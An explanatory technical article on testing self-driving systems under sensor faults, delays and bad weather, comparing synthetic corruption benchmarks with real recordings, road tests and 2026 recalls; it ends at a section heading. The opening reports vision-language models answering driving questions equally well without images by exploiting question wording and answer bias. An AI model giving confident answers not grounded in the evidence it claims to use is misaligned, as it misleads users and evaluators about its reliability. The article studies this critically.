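A vision-language model may give a convincing answer without relying on the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 of these models on questions about driving scenes. Their benchmark, DriveBench, covers 15 types of image damage and includes a test with no image. It scores written answers rather than planned paths. Many vision-language-action models build on models of this kind, though none of the 12 was newer than 2024.

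On multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clean images and 59.5% without images. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50% in both cases because it always answered "going ahead". Other models did worse without images, with the largest version of Qwen2-VL falling from 60% to 23.5%. People scored 93.3% with clean images and much lower with damaged ones.

The questions often named the camera and the object's position, so a model could guess, without using the image, that a vehicle in the middle of the front view was driving straight ahead. The original dataset was also unbalanced, with "going ahead" the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next move. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but some models still did as well without images as with them.

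Many of the models could recognise the corruption when asked about it. When the question mentioned the snow, darkness or other problem, several models more often replied that they could not tell what the vehicle was doing. The benchmark counts this reply as wrong, so their accuracy fell, by about 20 percentage points on average for LLaVA-NeXT. In a car, reporting that the image is unusable could be safer, since it would give the system a reason to slow down.

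## Fault injection while a simulated car is driving

In a closed-loop test, the harm a fault does depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a fault makes a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase steer half a degree too far to the left at 10 metres a second. The car is 16 centimetres off course after one second, 62 centimetres after two and 1.4 metres after three, because the offset grows with the square of the time. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, it crosses the line after about 2.3 seconds. If the fault clears after one second, a working planner steers back and the error hardly matters. An open-loop test would record the same half-degree error however long the fault lasted.

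### Driving score

Many closed-loop tests run in CARLA and report a driving score, which combines the distance covered with penalties for infractions. For *N* routes,

$$\text{driving score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_{j} p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

*R*ᵢ is the percentage of route *i* that the car completed, *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of type *j* infractions it committed on that route, and *p*ⱼ is the penalty factor for each one. Under CARLA's usual rules, the factor is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that covers 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38. A car that detects a dead camera and stops safely after 38% of the route gets about the same score.

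Because the penalties multiply, longer routes produce lower scores. If a car hits other vehicles at random, on average once per kilometre, the collisions reduce its expected score by about 6% on a 150-metre route and 45% on a 1.5-kilometre route. Scores from Longest6, an older set of long CARLA routes, are therefore not comparable with scores from *Bench2Drive*, a 2024 benchmark with short routes. Its 220 test routes are each about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026).

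The routes cover 44 types of situation, such as a vehicle cutting in on a highway, with five routes for each (*Bench2Drive-Plan*, 2026). A second measure, the success rate, is the share of routes that the car finishes with no infraction except driving too slowly. *Bench2Drive-Robust* (2026) extends the benchmark to camera-stream failures, errors in the ego state and control delay.

### Commands that arrive late

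In the standard version of Bench2Drive, the simulator waits while the planner calculates, so a slow planner pays no price for its slowness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, removed this allowance. Their planner takes about 110 milliseconds per decision. They let the simulated world keep moving for a fixed delay after each set of images, with the previous steering, throttle and brake commands still in force, and applied the new command only when the delay was over. They ran all 220 routes three times for each delay:

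| Delay | Decisions per second | Driving score | Success rate | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 | 80.30 | 56.4% | 372 |
| 100 ms | 10 | 75.62 | 52.1% | 344 |
| 500 ms | 2 | 50.24 | 16.7% | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 1 | 11.32 | 0.9% | 6 |

The next decision starts only after the delayed command takes effect, so a longer delay also means fewer decisions. The loss of 4.7 points at 100 milliseconds comes from lateness alone, because the planner still decides ten times a second. At 1,000 milliseconds, each command is based on images a second old and then stays in effect for another second. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 20 metres between the image and the end of the command. To separate the effect of late commands from that of fewer decisions, a tester could keep ten decisions a second and delay each by a second.

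Old images impaired driving much less than old commands in another of the team's experiments. The planner combines current images with a stored summary of earlier ones, which is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old. Without the current images, the driving score fell by 10.8 points and success in emergency-braking situations fell from 88% to 62%. The planner still received the car's current speed and sent its commands on time. Its training had also prepared it for old summaries, but apparently not for late commands, so the comparison partly reflects how closely each fault resembled its training conditions.

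The delay results come from a single planner that scores some way below the best on this benchmark. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports a driving score of 97.71 without injected faults. A better planner might leave larger gaps and so tolerate more delay, but its score without faults doesn't show whether it would.

### Searching for the faults that matter

A one-second delay that is harmless on an empty road may be fatal behind a braking lorry. With many faults, severities and moments to choose from, random injection wastes most runs on harmless combinations. AVFI, a tool from 2018, injected sensor failures and disturbed the inputs of neural networks during simulated driving. DriveFI (2019) used a probabilistic model of the car to select faults predicted to leave less clear road ahead than the car needed to stop, and then simulated those. For example, if a car travelling at 10 metres a second has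 30 metres of clear road and needs 25 to stop, a fault that delays braking by one second adds 10 metres to its stopping distance and leaves it 5 metres short.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built FADE, which searches while the driving software runs. They tested Apollo, which combines cameras and LiDAR, with 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults. For each fault they generated 100 traffic scenarios and proceeded as follows:

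1. Run the scenario without the fault, and continue only if Apollo drives safely.
2. Inject several versions of the fault with different settings, such as the angle by which a LiDAR has turned on its mount, and run the same scenario with each.
3. Score each version by how much it shortens the estimated time to a collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path.
4. Combine and randomly alter the settings of the best four versions, then repeat until the best four stay the same for three rounds.

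The first step excludes crashes that would have happened anyway. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which creates new settings by combining the most harmful ones. It found more violations than random settings did in the same number of runs.

The table gives the number of safety violations per 100 scenarios for some comparable faults, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Fault | In the camera | In the LiDAR |
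|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned on its mount | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted on its mount | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

The least harmful LiDAR fault, noise from a damaged circuit, caused more violations (51) than the most harmful camera fault, a broken lens (34.2). Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo using the LiDAR point cloud to locate and avoid obstacles, and the camera mainly to help classify them. Losing the LiDAR also reduced performance more than losing the camera in the detection benchmarks.

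The camera still mattered for traffic lights. When a colour fault gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped at the junction. With a yellowish tint, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. A benchmark that scores only 3D boxes around vehicles and pedestrians would miss both mistakes.

A result of 95 means that the search found harmful settings in about 95 of 100 scenarios. It is not the probability that a faulty sensor causes a crash, and a wider range of allowed settings could raise it. FADE also counts speeding, blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination as violations, so a safe stop caused by a broken LiDAR would count as one. Tian and colleagues did not grade the violations by severity.

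The results also depended on the method of simulating each fault. The team repeated the search using corruptions from an earlier benchmark instead of its own fault models. The benchmark's spatial misalignment caused 52.5 violations, compared with 95.9 for FADE's turned and shifted sensors. For fog, the two versions caused 0.3 and 0.2 violations.

To check the simulator, the team tried to reproduce some of the failures on a real car running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For example, they covered part of the lens with paper or turned the LiDAR by the angle that had caused the simulated failure. On average, 60% of the failures from a covered lens recurred, as did 62% from spots on the lens, 82% from a turned LiDAR, 80% from a shifted LiDAR and 92% from strong light. The team chose only faults that had often caused problems in simulation, so the experiment supports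 the simulator's predictions of failure but did not test whether faults that looked harmless in simulation, such as a slightly turned camera, are harmless on a road.

### Damage to part of a sensor

FADE's results suggest that software should rely less on a sensor once it is damaged. But if mud covers a tenth of the camera image, ignoring the whole camera throws away the other nine tenths. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents VG-SAF, a planner that estimates the reliability of each part of the image and the LiDAR scan separately.

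During training, a program adds one of eight camera faults or five LiDAR faults and records the damage at every point on a scale from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). Two networks, one for each sensor, learn to predict this damage as an uncertainty value. The planner gives less weight to uncertain areas and shifts weight between the sensors according to how reliable each is overall. On the Longest6 routes, it had a higher driving score than planners that combine the sensors without estimating their reliability, whether only the camera, only the LiDAR or both were degraded.

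The test routes and severities were new to the planner, but it had trained on largely the same kinds of fault. The gain may be smaller for a fault that nobody programmed, as with detectors trained on a benchmark's own corruptions. VG-SAF also outputs an overall uncertainty for the planned path, which rises when damage is severe or affects both sensors. Tao and colleagues suggest passing it to a safety controller, which could slow the car when neither sensor is good enough for reweighting to help.

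In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues tested driving agents in CARLA against image blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference with the camera, and small pixel changes that add ghost objects. All three attacks assume that the attacker doesn't know how the agent works internally. The first two imitate physical effects on the camera, while the third requires access to the image data, so comparing the agents' driving scores under each attack would not show which kind is more dangerous on a road.

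### Errors injected after perception

A tester can also bypass the sensors and alter the object list directly. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, call the resulting errors hallucinations, false perceptions that the rest of the software treats as real. Their program can remove an object, hide everything in one region, add a nonexistent object, deliver the list late, or make the reported positions drift in angle or in a straight line.

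One study ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with injected errors. Missing objects, blind regions, phantom objects, late data and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Straight-line drift did not, but it significantly reduced the smallest distance between the car and the nearest vehicle, an effect that counting collisions alone would have missed.

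The method needs no rendered images, and the same test works for any combination of sensors. It leaves open how often a real fault produces each error. Detection tests could supply that part. If *e* stands for a type of perception error, and each run has at most one,

$$P(\text{collision}\mid\text{fault}) = \sum_e P(e\mid\text{fault})\,P(\text{collision}\mid e)$$

If dirt on a lens hides a crossing vehicle for two seconds on 5% of approaches to a junction, and 10% of those detection gaps lead to a collision, the dirt causes about one collision per 200 approaches. This calculation requires the length and timing of each gap, which average precision does not record.

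### Simulated faults in a real car

Simulator tests can't easily show how well detector scores predict driving failures, because the simulator may be wrong. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) instead used a real Volkswagen Passat, fitted with a computer that corrupted the live camera images or LiDAR scans before the driving software received them. The car drove at 20 kilometres an hour on a public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings.

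The team tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering, and the other was a modular system that groups LiDAR points into objects and plans a path around them. They first applied 72 kinds of damage, 41 for the camera and 31 for the LiDAR, one at a time to a recording of the street and measured the effect on the software's output. Next, they checked that the program was fast enough to run in the car. On the road, they started with the strongest level of damage and tried weaker levels only after a failure.

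For the LiDAR system, the offline measure was the share of its normal detections that survived the damage. The table compares it with the result on the road:

| Change to the LiDAR scan | Detections kept, average | Detections kept, worst level | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38% | 23% | Collision at the two stronger levels |
| Beams removed | 75% | 65% | Collision at the two stronger levels |
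| Points thinned at random | 74% | 65% | Completed at the strongest level |
| Regions cut out | 94% | 91% | Completed at the strongest level |
| Isolated large errors | 96% | 95% | Failure at all three levels |
| Noise on nearby objects only | 97% | 95% | Collision at all three levels |

At worst, removing beams and thinning points reduced detections by the same share, but only removing beams caused a crash. With isolated large errors, the detector kept at least 95% of its detections, but the car failed every time. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that for this LiDAR system, strong detector degradation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a driving failure. In earlier spoofing trials by Sato and colleagues with a fingerprinting LiDAR, strong degradation had also not led to a driving failure.

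Timing explains part of the mismatch. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the object list, so the planner kept changing its path. The recording has five LiDAR scans a second, and at 20 kilometres an hour the car moves 1.1 metres between scans. Three misses in a row next to a parked car reduce the warning distance by more than 3 metres but barely change an average over two minutes. Another possible reason is that the offline measure counts only lost detections. Noise can also create false objects, and the car may hit a real object when it swerves around a false one.

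The camera results were similar. Simulated raindrops produced a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on the recording, but the car still completed the route at the strongest level. An effect like frosted glass produced an error of 0.23, but the car steered too sharply and failed at the three strongest levels. Some completed runs were also poor. After one change to the image contrast, the car finished the route, but with the most unstable steering of any successful run.

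Offline scores partly predicted failures on the road. The rank correlation between offline error and failure rate was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the LiDAR system, where 1 would be a perfect match. But none of the five camera settings with the largest offline error was among the five with the highest failure rate, and for LiDAR only two of the five were. A developer who used offline scores to choose a few faults for road testing would have missed most of the worst ones.

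The software had to corrupt each LiDAR scan within 200 milliseconds, which limited the faults the team could test. Two of the detailed snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the team replaced the slow weather models with simple ones that delete distant points at random and add false points near the car. The driving results for LiDAR in bad weather therefore apply to these approximations, not to the optical models that most detection benchmarks use.

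Training on damaged images helped the camera system. The team added one damaged copy of each training image, then tested the retrained and original networks with real mud or raindrops on the windscreen, low sun, or a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, and the original completed one. Both had learned to drive on the test street, though in a different season, so the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar road.

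The study also tested only one car on one street, mostly with a single run for each setting. Its steering network follows a 2016 design, and its LiDAR system finds objects by grouping nearby points, without a learned detector. Modern planners with memory and several sensors could respond differently. Still, the results from these two systems show that a small drop in detection does not always mean a small effect on driving.

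### Rendered images, scripted traffic and few routes

Simulators allow far more test runs than a real street does, but they are less realistic. CARLA renders its camera images with a graphics engine, so a fault injector corrupts images that already differ from photographs. A planner trained on these images may rely on clean edges and flat surfaces that real cameras never record, so blur may worsen its driving either more or less than it would on the road.

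The other road users are also simulated. If a car with a faulty camera hesitates at a junction, a human driver might wave it through, overtake it or run into the back of it. A scripted vehicle can only do what its program allows, so the number of collisions depends partly on how well the programmers made other vehicles allow for the car's errors.

Small sets of routes make the scores uncertain. If a planner succeeds on 56% of *n* independent routes, the standard error of its success rate is

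$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{n}}$$

The uncertainty from the choice of routes is 3.3 percentage points for 220 routes, 16 points for ten and 22 for the five routes of a single situation. Wang and colleagues report a spread of only 0.8 points between their three repetitions with no delay, but all three used the same 220 routes, so the spread doesn't include the variation between different sets of routes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five planners in heavy image noise on ten routes. Adapting the planners to the noise raised the driving score of all five. But where the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the highest-scoring one, which makes a chance improvement more likely. The ten routes total about 1.5 kilometres, which is too short to test a slow fault such as a camera gradually turning on its mount.

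Few of these tests include a fault monitor or a way to stop safely, although deployed cars may have both. Adding them could lower the score, since a stopped car completes less of its route. By contrast, *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score is biased towards standing still, so a fault that leaves a car stranded in its lane can make the ride look smoother. In the one-second delay test, 654 of 660 runs failed. Neither the driving score nor the success rate distinguishes the cars that crashed from those that stopped without crashing.

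## Synthetic corruption compared with real bad weather and dirty sensors

A simulated fog test can match real fog by producing realistic images and point clouds, by lowering scores about as much, or by ranking models in the same order. A correct ranking is mainly what a developer needs to choose between two detectors, but deciding whether a car may drive in fog requires knowing how much fog lowers the score. Suppose three detectors score 60, 55 and 50 in simulated fog but 30, 25 and 20 in real fog. The simulation ranks them correctly, but its scores are at least double the real ones.

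### What real recordings contain

Seeing Through Fog is the usual test set for LiDAR detectors in bad weather. It has 12,997 labelled samples, with 3D boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in clear weather, light fog, dense fog and snow. Some of its subsets are small. According to Hahner and colleagues, the dense-fog test set has 1,186 cars and 490 pedestrians but only 28 cyclists, so missing one more cyclist lowers cyclist recall by 3.6 percentage points.

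ACDC contains street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with pixel-by-pixel labels for the 19 classes used in Cityscapes. It also has photographs of roughly the same places in good conditions. Boreas contains camera, LiDAR and radar recordings from repeated drives of one route over about a year.

Even on a repeated route, the traffic differs from one drive to the next. Kilic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no public dataset had LiDAR scans of the same objects in the same positions in both real rain and clear weather. *FogDrive* (2026) provides matched scenes by rendering each one at several fog densities in CARLA, but the fog is simulated.

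Labeling is harder in bad weather because annotators have to work from the degraded data. If fog hides a car from every sensor, the car may get no label, and a detector isn't penalized for missing it. Corruption benchmarks have the opposite bias. They keep every label from the clean data, so a detector can be penalized for missing a car that the corruption has completely hidden.

Results from the Waymo dataset may show this effect. Its "level 2" score includes harder objects, such as those with very few LiDAR points. In the tests by Kilic and colleagues, including these objects lowered the score of the detector SECOND from 58.4 to 51.5 in clear weather, but only from 40.0 to 39.4 in real rain. Rain should make more objects faint, so the small drop may mean that annotators left many of them unlabelled.

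Real recordings are also rarely labelled with the severity of the weather. Hahner and colleagues had to group the snowy samples in Seeing Through Fog by how many points a snow-removal filter would delete from a small box in front of the car. They classed samples with 80 or more such points as "heavy snowfall". This count cannot be converted directly into the millimetres per hour that a snow simulator uses.

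Hardware faults are even rarer. If a camera fails on average once every 1,000 hours of driving, a 20-hour recording campaign has about a 2% chance of capturing a failure.

### Real and simulated anomalies in Beijing

*S2R-Bench* compares real and simulated anomalies recorded with the same equipment. Its test car carried a camera, an 80-beam LiDAR and two 4D radars, which measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. The car drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024, by day and night, through tunnels and on city streets, rural roads and highways. The dataset has 10,117 labelled frames in 151 sequences of about 20 seconds each.

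The real anomalies include 2,206 frames of light snow, 1,198 of moderate snow, 1,604 of fog and 600 of strong light. They also include images blurred by mist or dust on snowy days, and frames in which bumps misaligned the camera and LiDAR. For comparison, the team corrupted a few of its clear-weather sequences with four existing programs, including those by Dong, Kong and Beemelmanns and their colleagues.

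The table shows average precision for cars. PointPillars used the LiDAR and SMOKE used the camera, and both were trained only on clean data. The simulated figures are ranges across the programs. The camera range excludes the program by Kong and colleagues because it changes only point clouds.

| Condition | LiDAR, real | LiDAR, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
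| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Strong light | 31.1 | 24.6–33.2 | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 |

The LiDAR snow simulations may be less harsh than they look, because the simulated and real snow tests differ in their scenes as well as their weather. The LiDAR score of 33.2 recurs wherever a program apparently left the point cloud unchanged, so it is probably the score on the original clear-weather scenes. PointPillars scored much higher than that in real snow. Snow is unlikely to have helped it, so the snowy streets were probably easier, for example because the cars were closer.

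The fog results are more informative because the camera and LiDAR recorded the same scenes. In real fog, the camera detector almost failed while the LiDAR detector still worked fairly well, but in simulated fog their scores were similar. A developer relying on the simulation could therefore overestimate how much the camera would help in fog. However, the published real-fog scores for PointPillars and Focals Conv, which also uses images, are identical on two measures, suggesting a copying error.

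In the misalignment test, PointPillars scored 40.2 on the real recordings but only 3.7 to 6.8 on the simulated ones, even though it uses a single sensor and so does not need the camera and LiDAR to agree. The simulation shifts and rotates the point cloud but seems to leave the labels where they were, so a detector that finds every car in the shifted cloud would still get a low score.

The random noise the team used to simulate blur from mist or dust was also a poor substitute. Noise leaves edges in place, whereas mist on a lens smears them. The camera detector scored 15.0 on the real images and between 23.3 and 29.6 on the simulated ones.

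*S2R-Bench* counts a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one. For LiDAR with PointPillars, 3 of the 18 comparisons meet this standard. All three are for strong light, and in two of them the score is 33.2, which probably comes from undamaged data.

### How much real rain, fog and snow lower the score

The Waymo recordings allow a comparison of three rain simulators with real rain. Kilic and colleagues tested detectors trained in clear weather:

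| Test data | SECOND | Part-A² | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 58.4 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Real rain | 40.0 | 48.5 | 42.2 |
| LISA | 28.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Fog model adapted to rain | 50.8 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| Earlier rain model | 10.6 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

In a test by its developers, the LISA simulator overstated the loss of detection accuracy in rain by 7 to 17 points. The adapted fog model understated it by 10 to 15 points, and the earlier rain model overstated it by about 30 or more. LISA also ranked the PV-RCNN detector first, though Part-A² led by six points in real rain. The other two simulators ranked the detectors correctly, but so did the clear-weather scores. The real rain was recorded in different scenes and at unknown rates, so the simulators may not account for all of the mismatch.

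For PV-RCNN, simulation even reverses which weather is worse. The next table combines Dong and colleagues' results on KITTI-C, averaged over five severity levels, with results on Seeing Through Fog from the fog and snowfall studies by Hahner and colleagues:

| Weather | Clear score | Score in bad weather | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog | 84.4 | 79.5 | 6% |
| Real light fog | 77.1 | 70.2 | 9% |
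| Real dense fog | 77.1 | 46.0 | 40% |
| Simulated snow | 84.4 | 52.4 | 38% |
| Real light snowfall | 45.4 | 41.1 | 9% |
| Real heavy snowfall | 45.4 | 39.7 | 13% |

The clear-weather scores differ partly because the fog study accepted a looser match between predicted and true boxes, so only large differences in the relative drop mean much. Simulated fog was about as harmful as real light fog, but simulated snow caused a relative drop about three times as large as real heavy snowfall did. A developer who used KITTI-C to decide what to fix first would work on snow, although dense fog was the larger problem in the real recordings.

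### Training on simulated weather

Many papers validate a weather simulator by training detectors on its output and testing them in real weather. Hahner and colleagues found that training on simulated fog raised five detectors' average precision for cars in real dense fog by 1.0 to 4.6 points. Those detectors had lost 31 to 39 points compared with clear weather, so most of the loss remained. In their snow study, training seven detectors on simulated snow and wet roads gained 0.5 to 2.1 points in real heavy snowfall, while training on snow simulated with LISA made five of the seven slightly worse.

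These gains show that the simulated data was useful for training, but a simulator that produces useful training data can still be a poor test. The earlier rain model overstated the effect of rain more than the other two did, yet training on it gave PV-RCNN its largest gain in real rain, from 42.2 to 46.7. The same training lowered Part-A²'s score from 48.5 to 34.5. Training on LISA's simulated rain improved all three detectors.

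The variety of scenes in the simulated training data matters too. In *S2R-Bench*, PointPillars did worse in real snow after training on simulated anomalies than after training on clean data (37.1 against 54.1 in light snow). One likely reason is that the simulated set came from only a few original sequences.

### Whether models rank in the same order

Comparing rankings requires many models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested about two dozen semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. All were trained on Cityscapes, then tested on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on real images from ACDC. The score was mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their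 combined area, then averages the results over the classes.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that real scores rise in a straight line with synthetic ones. The correlation is strongest for snow, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that the synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a person. Images can therefore look unrealistic and still predict which models will do well. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which may partly be because ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

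Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further and argues that researchers no longer need to collect real corrupted images in the wild. The correlations don't support that, because they don't measure how much performance drops, and the correlation for fog is too low to use for choosing a model. With so few models, the fog correlation is also hard to distinguish from zero.

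The study correlates raw scores rather than drops from clean performance, so a model that is better at everything raises the correlation even if the synthetic corruptions don't measure robustness. Suppose model A scores 80 on clean images, 70 on synthetic damage and 50 in real weather, while model B scores 60, 40 and 45. A ranks first on both damaged sets. But A lost less than B on the synthetic images (10 points against 20) and more in real weather (30 against 15), so choosing the more robust model from the synthetic results would give the wrong answer.

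A synthetic benchmark should also predict real rankings better than clean scores do. In the fog study by Hahner and colleagues, the five detectors ranked in the same order in clear weather as in real dense fog, except that the last two swapped places. The segmentation study does not report how well clean scores alone predict the results on ACDC.

### Checks in rain halls and fog chambers

Researchers can control the weather indoors, so they can check a simulation against the sensor's raw signal. Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (*A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, 2023) did this for a LiDAR, using a large rain simulator in Japan and a fog hall in Germany. They modelled the sensor's detector and electronics as well as the droplets.

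Their results depended heavily on raindrop size. With the sizes measured in the hall, the simulated weakening of the signal was off by 16.2% on average. With the Marshall–Palmer distribution, a standard formula for drop sizes that LISA also uses, the error was 31.6%. The rain rate alone is therefore not enough to simulate rain accurately. The standard formula may still be accurate outdoors, since natural rain may have a different mix of drop sizes from artificial rain.

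Haider and colleagues also describe how light scattered back by droplets raises the background noise in the detector, which can hide a dark object close to the car without producing any false point. Programs that edit finished point clouds omit this effect.

For cameras, *SynFog* (2024) recreated a small fog chamber in 3D graphics software, with matching lights, objects and camera settings. As the real fog cleared, the team took a picture every second and measured the fog's density with a laser, then simulated fog of the same density. The simulated images matched the real ones well, but the test did not measure how well a detector performed on either set.

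Fog chambers are also small, and their fog is unusually even. In the *SynFog* chamber, fans spread the fog. The fog model that Hahner and colleagues set out to improve on was designed to reproduce measurements from a chamber 30 metres long, but a detector's hardest cases in fog are often farther away than that.

### Why severity 3 means different things

Benchmarks define severity levels separately for each corruption, by setting a parameter such as the width of a blur or the amount of noise. Level 3 of one corruption may therefore do more or less damage than level 3 of another. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the levels by comparing damaged images with their originals in three ways.

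The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), based on the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of the two images:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\ \text{decibels}$$

The table shows five ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A lower PSNR means more damage, as does a higher 1 − SSIM or LPIPS.

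| Corruption at level 3 | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Frost | 9.7 | 0.297 | 0.394 |

Frost and JPEG compression are 17 decibels apart, with frost causing roughly 50 times as much squared error. If a detector performs worse under frost than under compression at level 3, the most likely reason is that frost changes the image far more.

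The steps between levels are uneven too. Frost is slightly milder at level 4 than at level 3 by both PSNR and SSIM, and the PSNR for snow barely changes between levels 2 and 3. Becker and colleagues also show that "Gaussian blur" at the same level looks different in ImageNet-C than in a program designed for image-quality research.

Setting every corruption to the same PSNR would not reliably make them equally severe, because the three measures disagree. Frost is the most severe of the five by PSNR and SSIM, but noise is the most severe by LPIPS. None of them measures how hard the detector's task has become, since a smudge over a pedestrian can get the same score as one over the sky. *FogDrive* found that PSNR and SSIM failed to predict detection performance in fog. They also require a clean copy of the image, so they can't be applied to a photograph taken in real fog.

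One alternative is to match simulated weather to statistics of real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, does this for rain and snow. Each severity level must fall within the range of the middle 80% of real bad-weather images on selected measures of appearance. This rules out implausibly heavy snow, but *CrowdCC* states that it does not check whether models rank the same in real weather as in simulated weather.

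### Dirty lenses

Real images from dirty cameras are scarce. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes the lack of data as an obstacle to all research on blocked lenses, and names WoodScape, from the car-parts supplier Valeo, as the first published dataset of images from soiled cameras.

*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds synthetic dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling patterns based on WoodScape to nuScenes images. For dirt, its program divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, places random patches in each cell and makes them stronger where the image is bright. Its three severity levels do not correspond to measured amounts of dirt. The patches also spread dirt more evenly than a splash from a lorry, which might cover only one side of the lens.

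The road test by Lambertenghi and colleagues used real mud and water on a windscreen, but it was too small to show which synthetic dirt best predicts the effect of real dirt.

### Production sensors on a test track

On a test track, unlike in road recordings, testers can repeat the same scenario by day and by night, and they know where the other vehicle is without relying on a camera or LiDAR. Researchers have also used closed roads to test spoofing. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its 2026 crash-avoidance tests. These vary the standard scenarios, for example with darkness, roadside clutter or a target car at a slightly different angle.

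In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how these changes affect one production camera and one production radar. They mounted both on a saloon car driven by robots and used satellite positioning to locate the car and its target to within about 2 centimetres. For each distance, they recorded how often each sensor detected the target and how large its errors in position and speed were.

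Darkness had by far the largest effect. The camera detected the target much less often and misjudged its distance and speed more, while the radar was hardly affected. The camera also missed more target cars at 100 to 150 metres when they were at a different angle. When the target crossed the car's path, usually neither sensor detected it soon enough to compare the layers, even in standard conditions, because both had a limited view to the sides.

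Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the control software, without buying better sensors. They base this only on the layers that can be tested on a track, which excluded rain, fog, dirt and ice because Euro NCAP assesses those with data from public roads. They also left out changes in the target's appearance, because the target is a dummy and a sensor trained on real cars might stop recognising an altered dummy. Based on earlier research, they expect the weather and appearance layers to affect perception significantly. The study measured only what the sensors detected, not whether a car would have braked in time, and it did not include a LiDAR or a faulty sensor.

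## What failures on public roads look like

On a public road, nobody chooses the fault or keeps an undamaged copy of the sensor data. Investigators start from a crash or a near miss and work backwards. Five US cases from 2026 show how varied the failures are:

| Case | Condition | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, investigation upgraded in March | Glare, fog or dust | The software fails to detect that its camera view is degraded, or warns the driver too late |
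| Waymo, recall in May | Flooded lane on a faster road | The car detects the water and slows, but may not stop |
| Waymo, recall in June | Freeway construction zone | The car fails to recognise the zone, or gives priority to avoiding other hazards |
| Zoox, recall in July | Heavy smoke | The software may not detect the smoke and respond to it |
| Waymo, recall in November | Closed freeway lane | The car fails to recognise and avoid the closed lane |

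In the Tesla and Zoox cases, the surroundings obscured the view, while the Waymo recalls concern how the software interpreted or responded to a hazard. None of the reported problems involved a broken camera, LiDAR or radar.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

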